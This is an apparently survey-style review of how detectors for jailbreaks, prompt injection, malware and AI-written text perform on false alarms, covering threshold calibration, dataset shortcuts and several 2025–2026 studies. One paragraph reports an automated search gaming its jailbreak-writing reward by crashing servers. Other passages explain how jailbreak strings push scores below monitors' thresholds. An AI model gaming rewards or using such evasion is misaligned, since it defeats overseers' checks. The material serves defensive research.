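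The rolling-means probe averages scores over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so a single token with an unusually high score has little effect, while a harmful passage still produces a high score.

Penalizing false alarms more heavily did not reliably prevent them. An earlier version of the loss gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, so a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted 50 times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight once, after seeing very high rates of missed attacks, and they publish both sets of results. With the earlier weights, the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 0.14% of short coding prompts but 23.4% of long ones.

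For another probe, a 20-head rolling-means probe that used plain maxima at test time, penalising false positives more heavily raised the FPR on long prompts. That rate was 19.3% with the earlier weights, which carried the heavier penalty, and 6.5% with the later ones. The FPR on short prompts was 0.21% with the earlier weights and 0.4% with the later ones. A stricter threshold on the same probe cannot raise either rate, so the probe itself must have changed, presumably because the different weights favoured a different seed. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the loss did not measure how well each seed handled them.

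### Choosing the best of 100 seeds

Keeping the best of 100 seeds by validation loss should produce selection error. Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of this choice for each architecture by comparing the chosen seed with the seed with the median validation loss.

Choosing the best seed lowered the test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. For one of ten architectures, the chosen seed did slightly worse on the test data than the median seed. Choosing an architecture mattered far more. With median seeds, the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the linear probe.

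Picking the top scorer on validation data helped somewhat here and did very little harm. Picking each architecture's best seed by test loss, which would be cheating, would have lowered the test loss by about 0.021 on average, so picking by validation score achieved only a little over a third of the possible gain. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might close some of this gap.

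### What AlphaEvolve was rewarded for

AlphaEvolve is a search system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the best-scoring versions so far as examples. Kramár and colleagues gave it a simple attention probe as a starting point, and it generated and scored about 2,500 architectures. According to their appendix, the search tried to minimise the largest of five weighted errors on validation data:

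max(200·FPR_short, 40·FPR_long, 6.7·FPR_security, 4·FNR_short, 4·FNR_long),

where FNR is the share of attacks missed. The weights differ from those in the final loss because they ran the search early in the project.

A maximum is stricter than a weighted sum such as the reward R = TPR − λ·FPR, because a probe can't make up for false alarms in one group by catching more attacks. To bring this maximum down to 0.4, a probe must have an FPR of at most 0.2% on short prompts, 1% on long prompts and 6% on benign security prompts, and it must miss at most 10% of attacks.

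The paper is inconsistent about whether the reward included false alarms on long prompts. The main text says it did not. The appendix gives them a weight of 40 and explains that the search used some long-context data that the rest of the study kept for testing. The appendix is probably right, since it is more detailed and the paper's sample counts list 202 long benign prompts for validation. If so, the evolved probe was selected partly for its performance on long prompts, and its FPR of 1.72% on them isn't evidence that a search can produce probes that work on kinds of benign input not used in the search.

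To check whether this had contaminated their results, Kramár and colleagues retrained the evolved architecture on the final training data and also tried it on another model, Gemma 2 9B, with twelve public classification tasks. On those tasks it did about as well as the ordinary attention probe and better than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. This is some evidence that the design is generally sound. However, they measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so the result is little evidence about false alarms on long prompts.

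The evolved probes also take maxima over tokens, which shows that maxima don't always lead to many false alarms. The final design takes each feature's minimum as well as its maximum and learns how to weight them. As a prompt gets longer, maxima tend to rise and minima tend to fall, so with suitable weights the two changes could partly cancel. This may be why the probe avoided many false alarms, but that is a guess.

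The search reward left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and the clearest sign of this gap is that the evolved probes missed more of them. The attention probe missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, an early evolved probe missed 42%, and the final one missed 11%. On long attacks, which the reward included, misses fell from 88% to 8% and then to 5%. The pattern has an exception, because the final probe also did better than the attention probe on a separate set of disguised attacks written by a language model, missing 28% instead of 43%.

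Kramár and colleagues report that noise affected their architecture search. They think a large early improvement in the validation score came from lucky seeds, and the evolved probes improved less on the test data than on the validation data. They reduced the noise by scoring each candidate with several seeds. Nothing in their paper suggests that the search found a trick for avoiding false alarms on its benign examples.

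The other problem was reward hacking, where a search finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. This happened when the researchers used AlphaEvolve for a different job, writing jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. The researchers changed the scoring to count it as a failure, and say that such surprises were common.

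These results suggest that automatic search may not be the main cause of false alarms. Two versions of MultiMax, which researchers designed by hand for long prompts, had the worst false-alarm rates on long prompts in the study. The detector found by a 2,500-candidate search did well, and choosing among 100 seeds helped slightly.

Information about long prompts seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a program did the search. The AlphaEvolve reward probably included long prompts. The rolling-means probe was not trained or validated on them, but Kramár and colleagues had already learned from MultiMax when they designed it, and they selected it after comparing test results, so its test figures may be slightly optimistic.

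### Malware rules that never fired on benign files

Language models can also write detection rules, far more than analysts could check by hand. A natural safeguard is to run every rule on benign data and discard any that fire. This is equivalent to a reward with an infinite penalty for false alarms, and it guarantees an FPR of zero on the benign set used for filtering.

Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Windows malware in *Trident*. They worked from behaviour reports, which list what a program did when someone ran it in a sealed test environment. When they asked the language model Gemini 3 Pro to judge 500 benign reports directly, it wrongly called 8.8% of the programs malicious. So they had it write rules instead, each describing one suspicious behaviour, and checked the rules against benign programs. One rule, which flagged any program that changed the computer's internet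 proxy settings, fired on 158 of 7,006 benign programs.

The model wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples. Saul and colleagues kept a rule only if it ran properly, matched the sample it came from and flagged no benign program in the validation set, which came from the first month of their data. This left 8,648 rules. Together, these rules flagged 1.6% of benign programs on average, and no more than 3.5% in any month.

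A large collection of rules can easily have a noticeable false positive rate even if each rule rarely flags a benign program. If no two rules flagged the same benign program, each would need to flag only about one in 540,000 to produce a combined rate of 1.6%. A test on 7,000 benign programs is too small to detect such a low rate for a single rule.

The discarded rules can be used to estimate the FPR that the surviving rules will have on new benign programs from the same source. The estimate is the share of programs in the filtering set that were each the only one to set off a particular rule. If such a program had been missing from the set, that rule would have survived and the program would have caused a false alarm later. Good–Turing estimation uses the same reasoning to estimate how likely the next observation is to be of a kind not yet seen. In a set of 7,000 programs, an estimate of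 1.6% would correspond to about 112 programs that were each the only one to set off a rule. A much smaller count would suggest that most of the later false alarms came from changes in the benign software, which is coverage error.

To reduce the FPR, Saul and colleagues grouped similar rules into clusters and counted how many clusters matched each program. Among benign programs that matched between one and six clusters, 81% matched only one. When few clusters match, their system uses the language model's verdict, which lowered the average FPR to 0.24%. The full Trident system takes a majority vote among the rules, the language model and a conventional classifier that examines the file without running it. Its FPR was 0.03%, compared with 0.10% for the conventional classifier alone, and it caught more malware.

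The test used no external benign data. The later months come from the same public collection, BODMAS, as the first month, so the test covers changes over time but not a change of source. It also excluded nearly half of BODMAS's benign programs because they had no usable behaviour reports.

### Network rules repaired after false alarms

A developer can try to narrow a rule that fires on benign data instead of discarding it. *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) presents a system that does this for Suricata, a widely used program that checks network traffic against written rules. A language model reads a recording of malware's network traffic and writes candidate rules. The system then checks that Suricata accepts each rule, that the rule fires on the original malware recording, and that it does not fire on a collection of benign recordings.

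If a rule fires on benign traffic, the system gives the language model the benign connections that set the rule off and the malware connections it matched, so the model can look for a condition that separates them. If three attempts fail, the system drops the rule. Across all kinds of fault, including syntax errors, about half of the 247 attempted repairs succeeded.

The step that makes sure rules fire on the malware recording raised the false positive rate from 0.091% to 0.128%, apparently because rules altered or selected for this purpose also fired on more benign traffic. Adding the benign check then lowered the rate to 0.006% and hardly changed the quality of detection.

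Rehman and colleagues define the FPR as the share of benign recordings on which a generated set of rules raises at least one alert. The figure of 0.006% must be an average over the rule sets written for 1,296 malware recordings, because the main collection had only 981 benign recordings, and a rule set that raised an alert on just one of them would have an FPR of about 0.1%. An organisation that installed all of those rule sets together would have an FPR between about 0.1% and 8% on the same benign recordings, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped.

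The benign recordings used to repair rules were separate from those used to measure the FPR, but both came from the same collection. The comparison can therefore expose selection error but not coverage error. The separation was also incomplete. The system uses a library of common benign traffic to remove harmless connections from a malware recording before the language model sees it. Rehman and colleagues built this library from all 981 recordings, apparently including those they later used to measure the FPR.

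They used 191 benign recordings from another source to test whether the system would write rules when given harmless traffic. It wrote one, about an outdated encryption protocol. This is a good result, but the test didn't measure how often the rules written from malware would fire on those recordings.

The benign data were also easy in that no recording from either source triggered a false alarm from ET Open, the public set of expert-written rules that the study uses as its reference.

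### How Sublime Security scores e-mail rules

Sublime Security, an e-mail security company, has a language-model system that writes a detection rule from a single malicious e-mail. It tests the rule on that e-mail, searches past mail for other matches, and revises the rule in light of the true and false positives it finds. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, score the finished rule with

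score = ½ · (TP / hits + unique TP / hits).

Here "hits" is the number of e-mails the rule flags, TP is the number of those that are malicious, and unique TP is the number of those malicious e-mails that no other rule in the company's main collection flags. The score is the average of ordinary precision and the fraction of hits that are unique TPs. Neither term measures the FPR or the share of attacks the rule catches.

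As a result, very narrow rules can score well. A human-written rule for fake voicemail notifications flagged 344 e-mails, of which 304 were malicious, and scored 0.826. The system's rule for the same kind of attack flagged only six e-mails, all malicious, and scored 0.917.

Bertiger and colleagues compare eleven pairs of human-written and generated rules. In ten pairs, the generated rule flagged fewer e-mails than the human one and had no false positives. In the other pair, for e-mails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the generated rule was broader. It caught 116 malicious e-mails with 16 false positives, while the human rule caught 33 with 2 false positives. Across all eleven pairs, both kinds of rule had a precision of about 98%, but the human rules found about four and a half times as many malicious e-mails.

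The test used about 45,000 e-mails that people had submitted to the company for analysis over 14 days. Precision depends heavily on the proportion of malicious mail, which was probably much higher in this set than in an ordinary inbox because people mostly submit mail that already looks suspicious. Bertiger and colleagues report no test on external benign mail. They note that Sublime's rules normally send an e-mail for further checks instead of blocking it, which makes a false alarm less harmful.

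### Tuned rules and unfamiliar attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares tuned and untuned rules on simulated activity in a large company. To imitate the exclusions that analysts write, the program spends the first twelve hours recording which rules fire on benign activity and which person, machine or service triggers them, then suppresses those combinations. Tuning reduced false alerts from about 4,310 a day to 62, but it also reduced the share of attacks found from 69% to 60%.

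The rules and their exclusions were fixed when the simulator had 16 types of attack, and its author later added ten more. The tuned rules had a recall of 85% on the original types and 22% on the new ones. More elaborate methods that combine weak signals about the same person or machine had a recall of 90% to 97% on the original types, but did little better than the rules on the new ones, at 22% to 30%.

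Tuning on benign activity probably accounts for only part of this drop. Three of the ten new types consist of unusually large transfers that appear in only one log, and no method with a tolerable number of false alerts found any of them. Three others were detected almost only by a method that looks for unusual sequences of events. Untuned rules might well have missed these six types too. The study does not report the untuned rules' recall separately for old and new types, which would have settled the question. It does show that recall on familiar attacks can be a very poor guide to recall on new ones, much as the FPR on familiar benign data can be a poor guide to the FPR on new benign data.

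Thresholds held up fairly well on fresh data from the same simulator. The study set them on three simulated periods, allowing ten false alerts a day, and applied them unchanged to seven others. The tuned methods that combine signals averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false alerts a day, but each exceeded ten a day in two to four of the seven periods.

The tuned rules themselves have no external test, because they match the simulator's own log format. The study did run several other methods on external data, after letting them learn what was normal there:

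| External data | Method | Attacks found | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT, simulated insider threats from another generator | Baselines of each person's normal behaviour | 89% | 291 |
| CERT | Combined signals | 46–47% | 1.5–5.4 |
| LANL, real login records | Baselines of normal behaviour | 37% | 32,000 |
| LANL | Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 0% | About 3 |

On CERT, combining signals cut false alerts by a factor of at least fifty but lost about half of the recall, a trade-off similar to the one in the simulator. On LANL, it produced no useful trade-off, because the intruders' logins looked like the millions of legitimate first-time logins to a computer, and the single kind of log offered little other evidence to combine.

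The same study directly measured coverage error in a trained detector. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, was trained on malware and on benign Windows programs built with several common sets of programming tools. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.09% of benign programs built with those tools, but 29.9% of benign programs built with Microsoft's tools, which its training data had left out. Giving the network whole files instead of shortened ones didn't help. A decision-tree model that used structural features of the files did much better, catching 99.2% of the malware at an FPR of 0.1% on the same unfamiliar programs.

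## Why does a threshold set on curated text misfire on real users' text?

To set a threshold, developers usually first choose an acceptable FPR, α. They then run the detector on a sample of benign inputs, called the calibration set, and place the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, so that only a share α of the scores exceed it. With 200 benign prompts and α = 5%, ten prompts score above the threshold.

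This rule gives the intended FPR only on inputs that score like the calibration set. Conformal thresholds refine the rule to provide a guarantee, but the guarantee has the same condition. If real users' harmless prompts tend to score higher than curated ones, the threshold is too low for them, which is a coverage error.

For example, suppose that scores on curated benign prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if real prompts score 0.7 higher on average, or have the same average but are 1.3 times as spread out:

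| Target FPR | Threshold | FPR if real prompts score 0.7 higher | FPR if real scores are 1.3 times as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 17% | 10% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.84% | 0.87% |

The relative error grows as the target false-alarm rate gets stricter. At a target of 5%, the higher-scoring prompts cause 3.4 times as many false alarms as planned, and at 0.1% they cause 8.4 times as many.

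A change in how much features vary can raise false alarms, and it is easy to overlook because the averages still match. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studied detectors that flag inputs unlike the data a system was built for. Across 96 settings with image, text and document data, detectors calibrated on their training data for a false positive rate of 10% had an actual rate of 19.4%. Calibrating them on held-out test data gave 10.0%. Correcting the features' averages closed none of the gap, while correcting both averages and variances, with full knowledge of the test data, closed about 75%. Detectors may also give unusually low scores to the data they were fitted to, so some of the gap may come from overfitting rather than a change in the inputs.

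### Jailbreak detectors on real prompts

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a jailbreak detector called MTK. At each layer of the language model, MTK ranks a fixed set of benign and malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the average rank of the nearest benign ones. It flags the prompt if these averages change from layer to layer in a way that is unusual for benign prompts. The paper reported a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 5% on Llama-2. Its ordinary benign prompts came from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions.

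*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested MTK's published code and four other detectors on real users' prompts. Three of the four, like MTK, use a model's internal signals: a linear probe; GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts; and HiddenDetect, which looks for activations associated with refusal. The fourth, windowed perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts each stretch of a prompt.

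They set every threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts from real users. On new Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, the false-positive rates were:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
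| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, too, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%. The exception on both datasets was HiddenDetect on Mistral, whose threshold was too high for real prompts and gave an FPR of 1.6% on WildChat.

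Some of these differences could be due to chance, because 200 prompts give only a rough estimate of the threshold for a 5% FPR. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) randomly splits the same data 20 times, each time into 200 examples for calibration and 800 for testing. With a target of 5%, the measured FPR averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%. But Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would push a rate above about 9% only one time in twenty. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are above 9%, and most of the combinations stay above the limit after correcting for multiple comparisons.

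The small calibration set does not explain the excess false positives either. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, MTK's FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

The "benign" prompts from real users may also have included jailbreaks, in which case some of the false alarms were correct. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference, which rules out the obvious cases. But WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, so less obvious attacks could remain.

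For MTK and the linear probe, part of the explanation is that Dolly supplied 300 of their 800 benign reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues kept those 300 out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts resemble them and so get unusually low scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still exceeded its target false-alarm rate on all four models. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly.

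### What recalibration costs

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts instead. On other ToxicChat prompts, MTK's FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average TPR over twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The linear probe's average TPR fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The earlier TPRs had depended on thresholds that flagged far more than 5% of real users' prompts.

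The averages hide much larger differences between families. These are some of MTK's results with the ToxicChat threshold:

| Attack family | Model | AUROC | Attacks caught at a target FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds an optimised string of text) | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
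| AutoDAN (evolves a jailbreak template) | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |

As in the earlier AUROC example, this can happen when a family's attacks all score just below the top few percent of benign prompts. SAA on Llama-2 came close to this, with its TPR rising from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If attack and benign scores had followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, a threshold at 5% FPR would have caught about 72% of the attacks. For SAA on Llama-3, the same calculation gives about 63%, but MTK caught only 0.2%.

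The original SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second set with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 96.9% of these without the added string and 0.7% with it, because the string lowered their scores below the threshold.

At a target FPR of 1%, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest average TPR of any detector that uses internal signals, at only 41.6%. MTK had a higher AUROC on that model (0.962 against 0.938) but caught only 17.4% of attacks on average. Even the 1% target is ten times the 0.1% that Jacob and colleagues used for prompt injection.

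AUROC can even put detectors in the wrong order. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.574, little better than guessing, while MTK's was 0.935. But at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. Perplexity caught every SAA prompt, because the added strings are so unusual, but few attacks of most other kinds. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms might reasonably prefer perplexity to MTK, or use both.

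The same gap appears in ordinary text classifiers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts and tested detectors on 647 harmful requests. When the requests were worded indirectly, the classifier WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but flagged only 54% of them. An attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 and flagged 45%. Of the requests the language model answered, WildGuard flagged 47% and the attention probe 22%.

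### An essay detector that flagged nine in ten human essays

In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) report a much larger failure when thresholds were applied to new text. They trained detectors of AI-written text on six kinds of writing, including student essays, and chose thresholds on a test set with 12,571 human essays. They then imitated use in a school by applying the same thresholds to essays from other collections. The new human essays included some written in English by university students in South Korea. The AI-written essays had been altered, for example by paraphrasing.

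One detector was a ModernBERT network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The other was a larger network, DeBERTa-V3-large, trained with an alternative loss. Their false-positive rates were:

| How the threshold was set | Cross-entropy, original essays | Cross-entropy, new essays | Alternative loss, original essays | Alternative loss, new essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target FPR of 5% | 4.86% | 94.69% | 4.97% | 15.61% |
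| Target FPR of 1% | 0.99% | 92.88% | 0.99% | 2.98% |
| Target precision of 99% | 0.36% | 92.37% | 0.35% | 0.66% |
| Fixed at a score of 0.5 | 0.09% | 91.41% | 1.77% | 5.91% |

At every threshold, the cross-entropy detector flagged a larger share of the new human essays than of the AI-written ones. At the fixed threshold, it flagged 91.4% of the human essays and 85.7% of the AI-written ones.

Thorat and Caines point to the very low thresholds set on the original essays. The human essays in that collection scored so close to zero that a 5% FPR target put the threshold at 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can't be the main cause, because the FPR on the new essays was still 91% with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The detector gave most of the new human essays high AI scores, perhaps because it had learned shortcuts that worked only on the original collection.

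Cross-entropy judges each text separately by how close its score is to the correct label. The alternative loss compares pairs. For an AI-written text i and a human text j, it computes a penalty ℓᵢⱼ that grows as the human text's score approaches or exceeds that of the AI-written text. For each AI-written text it then combines the penalties over all n human texts as

λ log [(1/n) Σⱼ exp(ℓᵢⱼ/λ)],

where λ is a setting unrelated to the price of false alarms introduced earlier. When λ is large, this is close to the average penalty. When λ is small, it is close to the largest penalty, so training concentrates on the human texts with the highest scores, which are the ones that cause false alarms at a strict threshold. A similar step gives extra weight to the AI-written texts that are hardest to detect.

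The two detectors differed in size as well as loss, since DeBERTa-V3-large has about three times as many parameters as ModernBERT. Thorat and Caines also trained each network with each loss and scored them on the part of the curve where the TPR is at least 40% and the FPR at most 30%. On the new essays, switching from cross-entropy to the alternative loss raised ModernBERT's score from 27 to 50 out of 100 and DeBERTa-V3-large's from 60 to 89, so the network and the loss both seem to matter. However, the alternative loss lowered the score of a third network, distilRoBERTa, from 39 to 31.

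ModernBERT's score of 27 also implies that, at some much higher threshold, the detector would have had an FPR below 30% on the new essays and still caught over 40% of the AI-written ones. Raising the threshold could therefore have removed most of the false alarms. But a school would need an FPR far below 30%, and we can't tell from the score how many AI-written essays the detector could have caught at an FPR of 1%.

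### What a new threshold can repair

Changing a threshold moves a detector along a fixed curve of TPR against FPR. Developers can check whether a new threshold will solve the problem by drawing that curve with benign inputs from real users, separately for each kind of attack, and looking for a point where both rates are acceptable. For MTK and SAA on Llama-2, there is such a point if an FPR of 7.6% is acceptable. For HiddenDetect and SAA on Llama-3, there isn't. The AUROC is 0.09 because most benign prompts score higher than the attacks, so any threshold that catches the attacks also flags most benign prompts.

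In the second case, developers have to change how the detector computes its scores, which can have side effects. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and recalibrated. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same references with ordinary malicious prompts left the TPR for SAA at 0.2%, so the gain came from the shape of the new references. But on Mistral, the SAA-shaped references lowered the TPR for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4%, and for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

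If a new threshold is the right fix, developers should set it using more than one benign source. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a test for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify a model's output. A threshold set for an FPR of 1% on one model's unwatermarked text flagged 4.7% of human text and 4.1% of text from another family of models. Computing a threshold for each of four sources and using the highest kept the FPR near 1% on all of them and reduced the TPR modestly. The source that required the highest threshold varied between runs, so developers could not have reliably picked it in advance.

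Pooling the sources into one calibration set is weaker, because the overall FPR can be right while one source has far too many false alarms. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) calibrated detectors of AI-written text for an FPR of 0.1% on 3,000 human documents, split equally among eight types of text, such as news, recipes and reviews. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 21 of 7,521 new human documents, or 0.28%. For its worst type, the upper confidence limit on the FPR was 1.44%, which corresponds to about 8 observed false alarms in 1,000 documents, or eight times the target. Setting a separate threshold for each type would need much more data, because the calibration set had only 375 documents of each type, too few to locate the score that one document in a thousand exceeds.

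Another problem with calibrating on live traffic is that it contains attacks. Suppose that 2% of a service's traffic is attacks, that every attack scores higher than every benign input, and that the developers set the threshold to flag the top 1% of all traffic. The detector then raises no false alarms but misses half the attacks, although a threshold that flagged the top 2% would have caught them all.

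Balachandran gives a method that adjusts for attacks in the traffic without needing labels. In 1,695 test cases where the benign data had changed, its FPR averaged 4.2%, below the target of 10%, and it achieved a median of 67% of the TPR possible with full information.

Balachandran also proves that no method without labels can avoid such losses in the worst case. Suppose that 5% of the traffic is attacks, and that they score exactly like the top tenth of benign inputs. Together, the attacks and that top tenth make up 5% + 10% × 95% = 14.5% of the traffic. Entirely benign traffic whose scores had shifted upwards could produce the same scores, and a detector with an FPR limit of 10% may flag at most 10% of that traffic. Without labels, the detector cannot distinguish the two cases, so it can flag at most 10% of the traffic in either one, and it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the attacks.

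## What does a detector learn when its examples come from a few datasets?

Developers usually assemble a detector's training data from public datasets. Many of these contain only attacks, such as a collection of jailbreaks, and many others contain only harmless text, such as a collection of questions for chatbots. Any feature that distinguishes the attack datasets from the harmless ones therefore helps predict whether a training example is malicious, even if the feature has nothing to do with attacks. When a detector relies on such features, machine-learning researchers call it shortcut learning.

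Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 harmless questions from one source and 10,000 emails from another, and every email contains an injected instruction. A marker that flags any text with a "Subject:" line catches all the attacks and raises no false alarms, so it gets the highest possible reward however heavily false alarms are penalized. A marker that looks for instructions addressed to an AI assistant might catch 90% of the attacks with an FPR of 0.5%, so its reward would be lower. In use, the first marker flags every email, including harmless ones. Splitting the data at random into training and test parts doesn't reveal this problem, because the emails in both parts are all malicious.

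### Holding out whole datasets

Source hold-out does expose the problem. Developers train the detector on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* applied the method to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. Two of the datasets used the same set-up, so the study merged them for this test, leaving 17. Six of these contained only attacks, five only benign prompts, and six both. The detector was a linear probe that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message.

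| How the study tested the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| New samples from six of the datasets | 0.997 |
| Datasets left out of training | 0.912 |

Five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. If luck in choosing the probe had inflated the first figure, new samples from the same datasets should have given a lower one. They gave practically the same figure, so the drop to 0.912 is coverage error and not selection error. (The new samples came from only the six datasets that have official test sets, so the comparison doesn't cover all the sources.)

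False alarms on one of the six datasets follow the same pattern. At a threshold of 0.5, a probe trained on Enron emails and the other datasets flagged 0.8% of 4,000 new Enron emails. A probe trained without Enron flagged 17.4% of Enron emails. These are two different probes, so the comparison measures the cost of leaving a source out of training, not a change in one detector's FPR. The rates for all five benign datasets, each left out in turn, were:

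| Dataset left out | Content | Prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Instructions | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 9,997 | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |
| Enron | Workplace email | 10,000 | 17.4% |

The Dolly dataset had the lowest rate, and Tehabsim and colleagues used it to set thresholds that proved too low for real users' prompts.

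Enron may have the highest rate because it supplied nearly all the harmless email. Without it, the training data still included about 10,000 malicious emails from the LLMail-Inject challenge. It also included BIPIA's prompts, 95% of which are malicious and some of which are built around emails. Looking like an email was then a good sign of an attack, as with the "Subject:" marker. The study didn't test this explanation, but Enron had the highest FPR of the five with all seven combinations of layer and token position, between 14.5% and 18.9%.

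AUROC also fell with three other language models, from above 0.99 in cross-validation to between 0.829 and 0.920 on left-out datasets. But results on a single dataset could vary widely between models. When the study left out InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore has to repeat the whole test.

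Single-class datasets can't be the only cause, because performance also fell on datasets with both attacks and benign prompts, where knowing the dataset doesn't reveal the label. On jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1% when it had not. Perhaps the attacks in a mixed dataset share wording or templates that its benign prompts lack, in which case a probe could learn those instead of anything general about attacks.

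### Features that depend on one dataset

The next step was to identify which features of the activations were shortcuts. Single activation values are hard to interpret, so the study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active on a typical token.

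A classifier trained on these features could identify the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The features therefore contain the information a detector would need to use the dataset as a shortcut. This doesn't show that the attack detector uses that information, because emails and coding questions would be easy to tell apart either way.

To measure dependence on particular datasets, the study compared the detector's weights with and without each dataset. If feature j has weight wⱼ in the full detector and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is left out, its retention score is

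rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A score near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If leaving out one dataset cuts a weight from 2 to 0.06, the score is 0.03. The study found that score for one feature when it left out jayavibhav. In the full data, that feature was much more active on attacks than on benign prompts, so simply checking where it fires would not have revealed that it depended on one dataset.

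Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B scored below 0.5, and the study calls these shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. A useful feature can also score low. If only one dataset contains injections in tool output, a feature that does detect them will lose much of its weight when that dataset is removed. Still, the features with high scores separated attacks from benign prompts better on average and fired more evenly across the malicious data, which is some evidence that the score measures something useful.

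### Seven repairs that failed

The study tried seven ways to make the probe depend less on the dataset. These are the changes in its accuracy on left-out datasets:

| Repair | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
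| Weight prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance benign and malicious prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Accuracy combines false alarms and missed attacks, so we can't tell from these totals how the FPR changed. The totals are also small, for a probe whose accuracy on left-out datasets was 81.8%.

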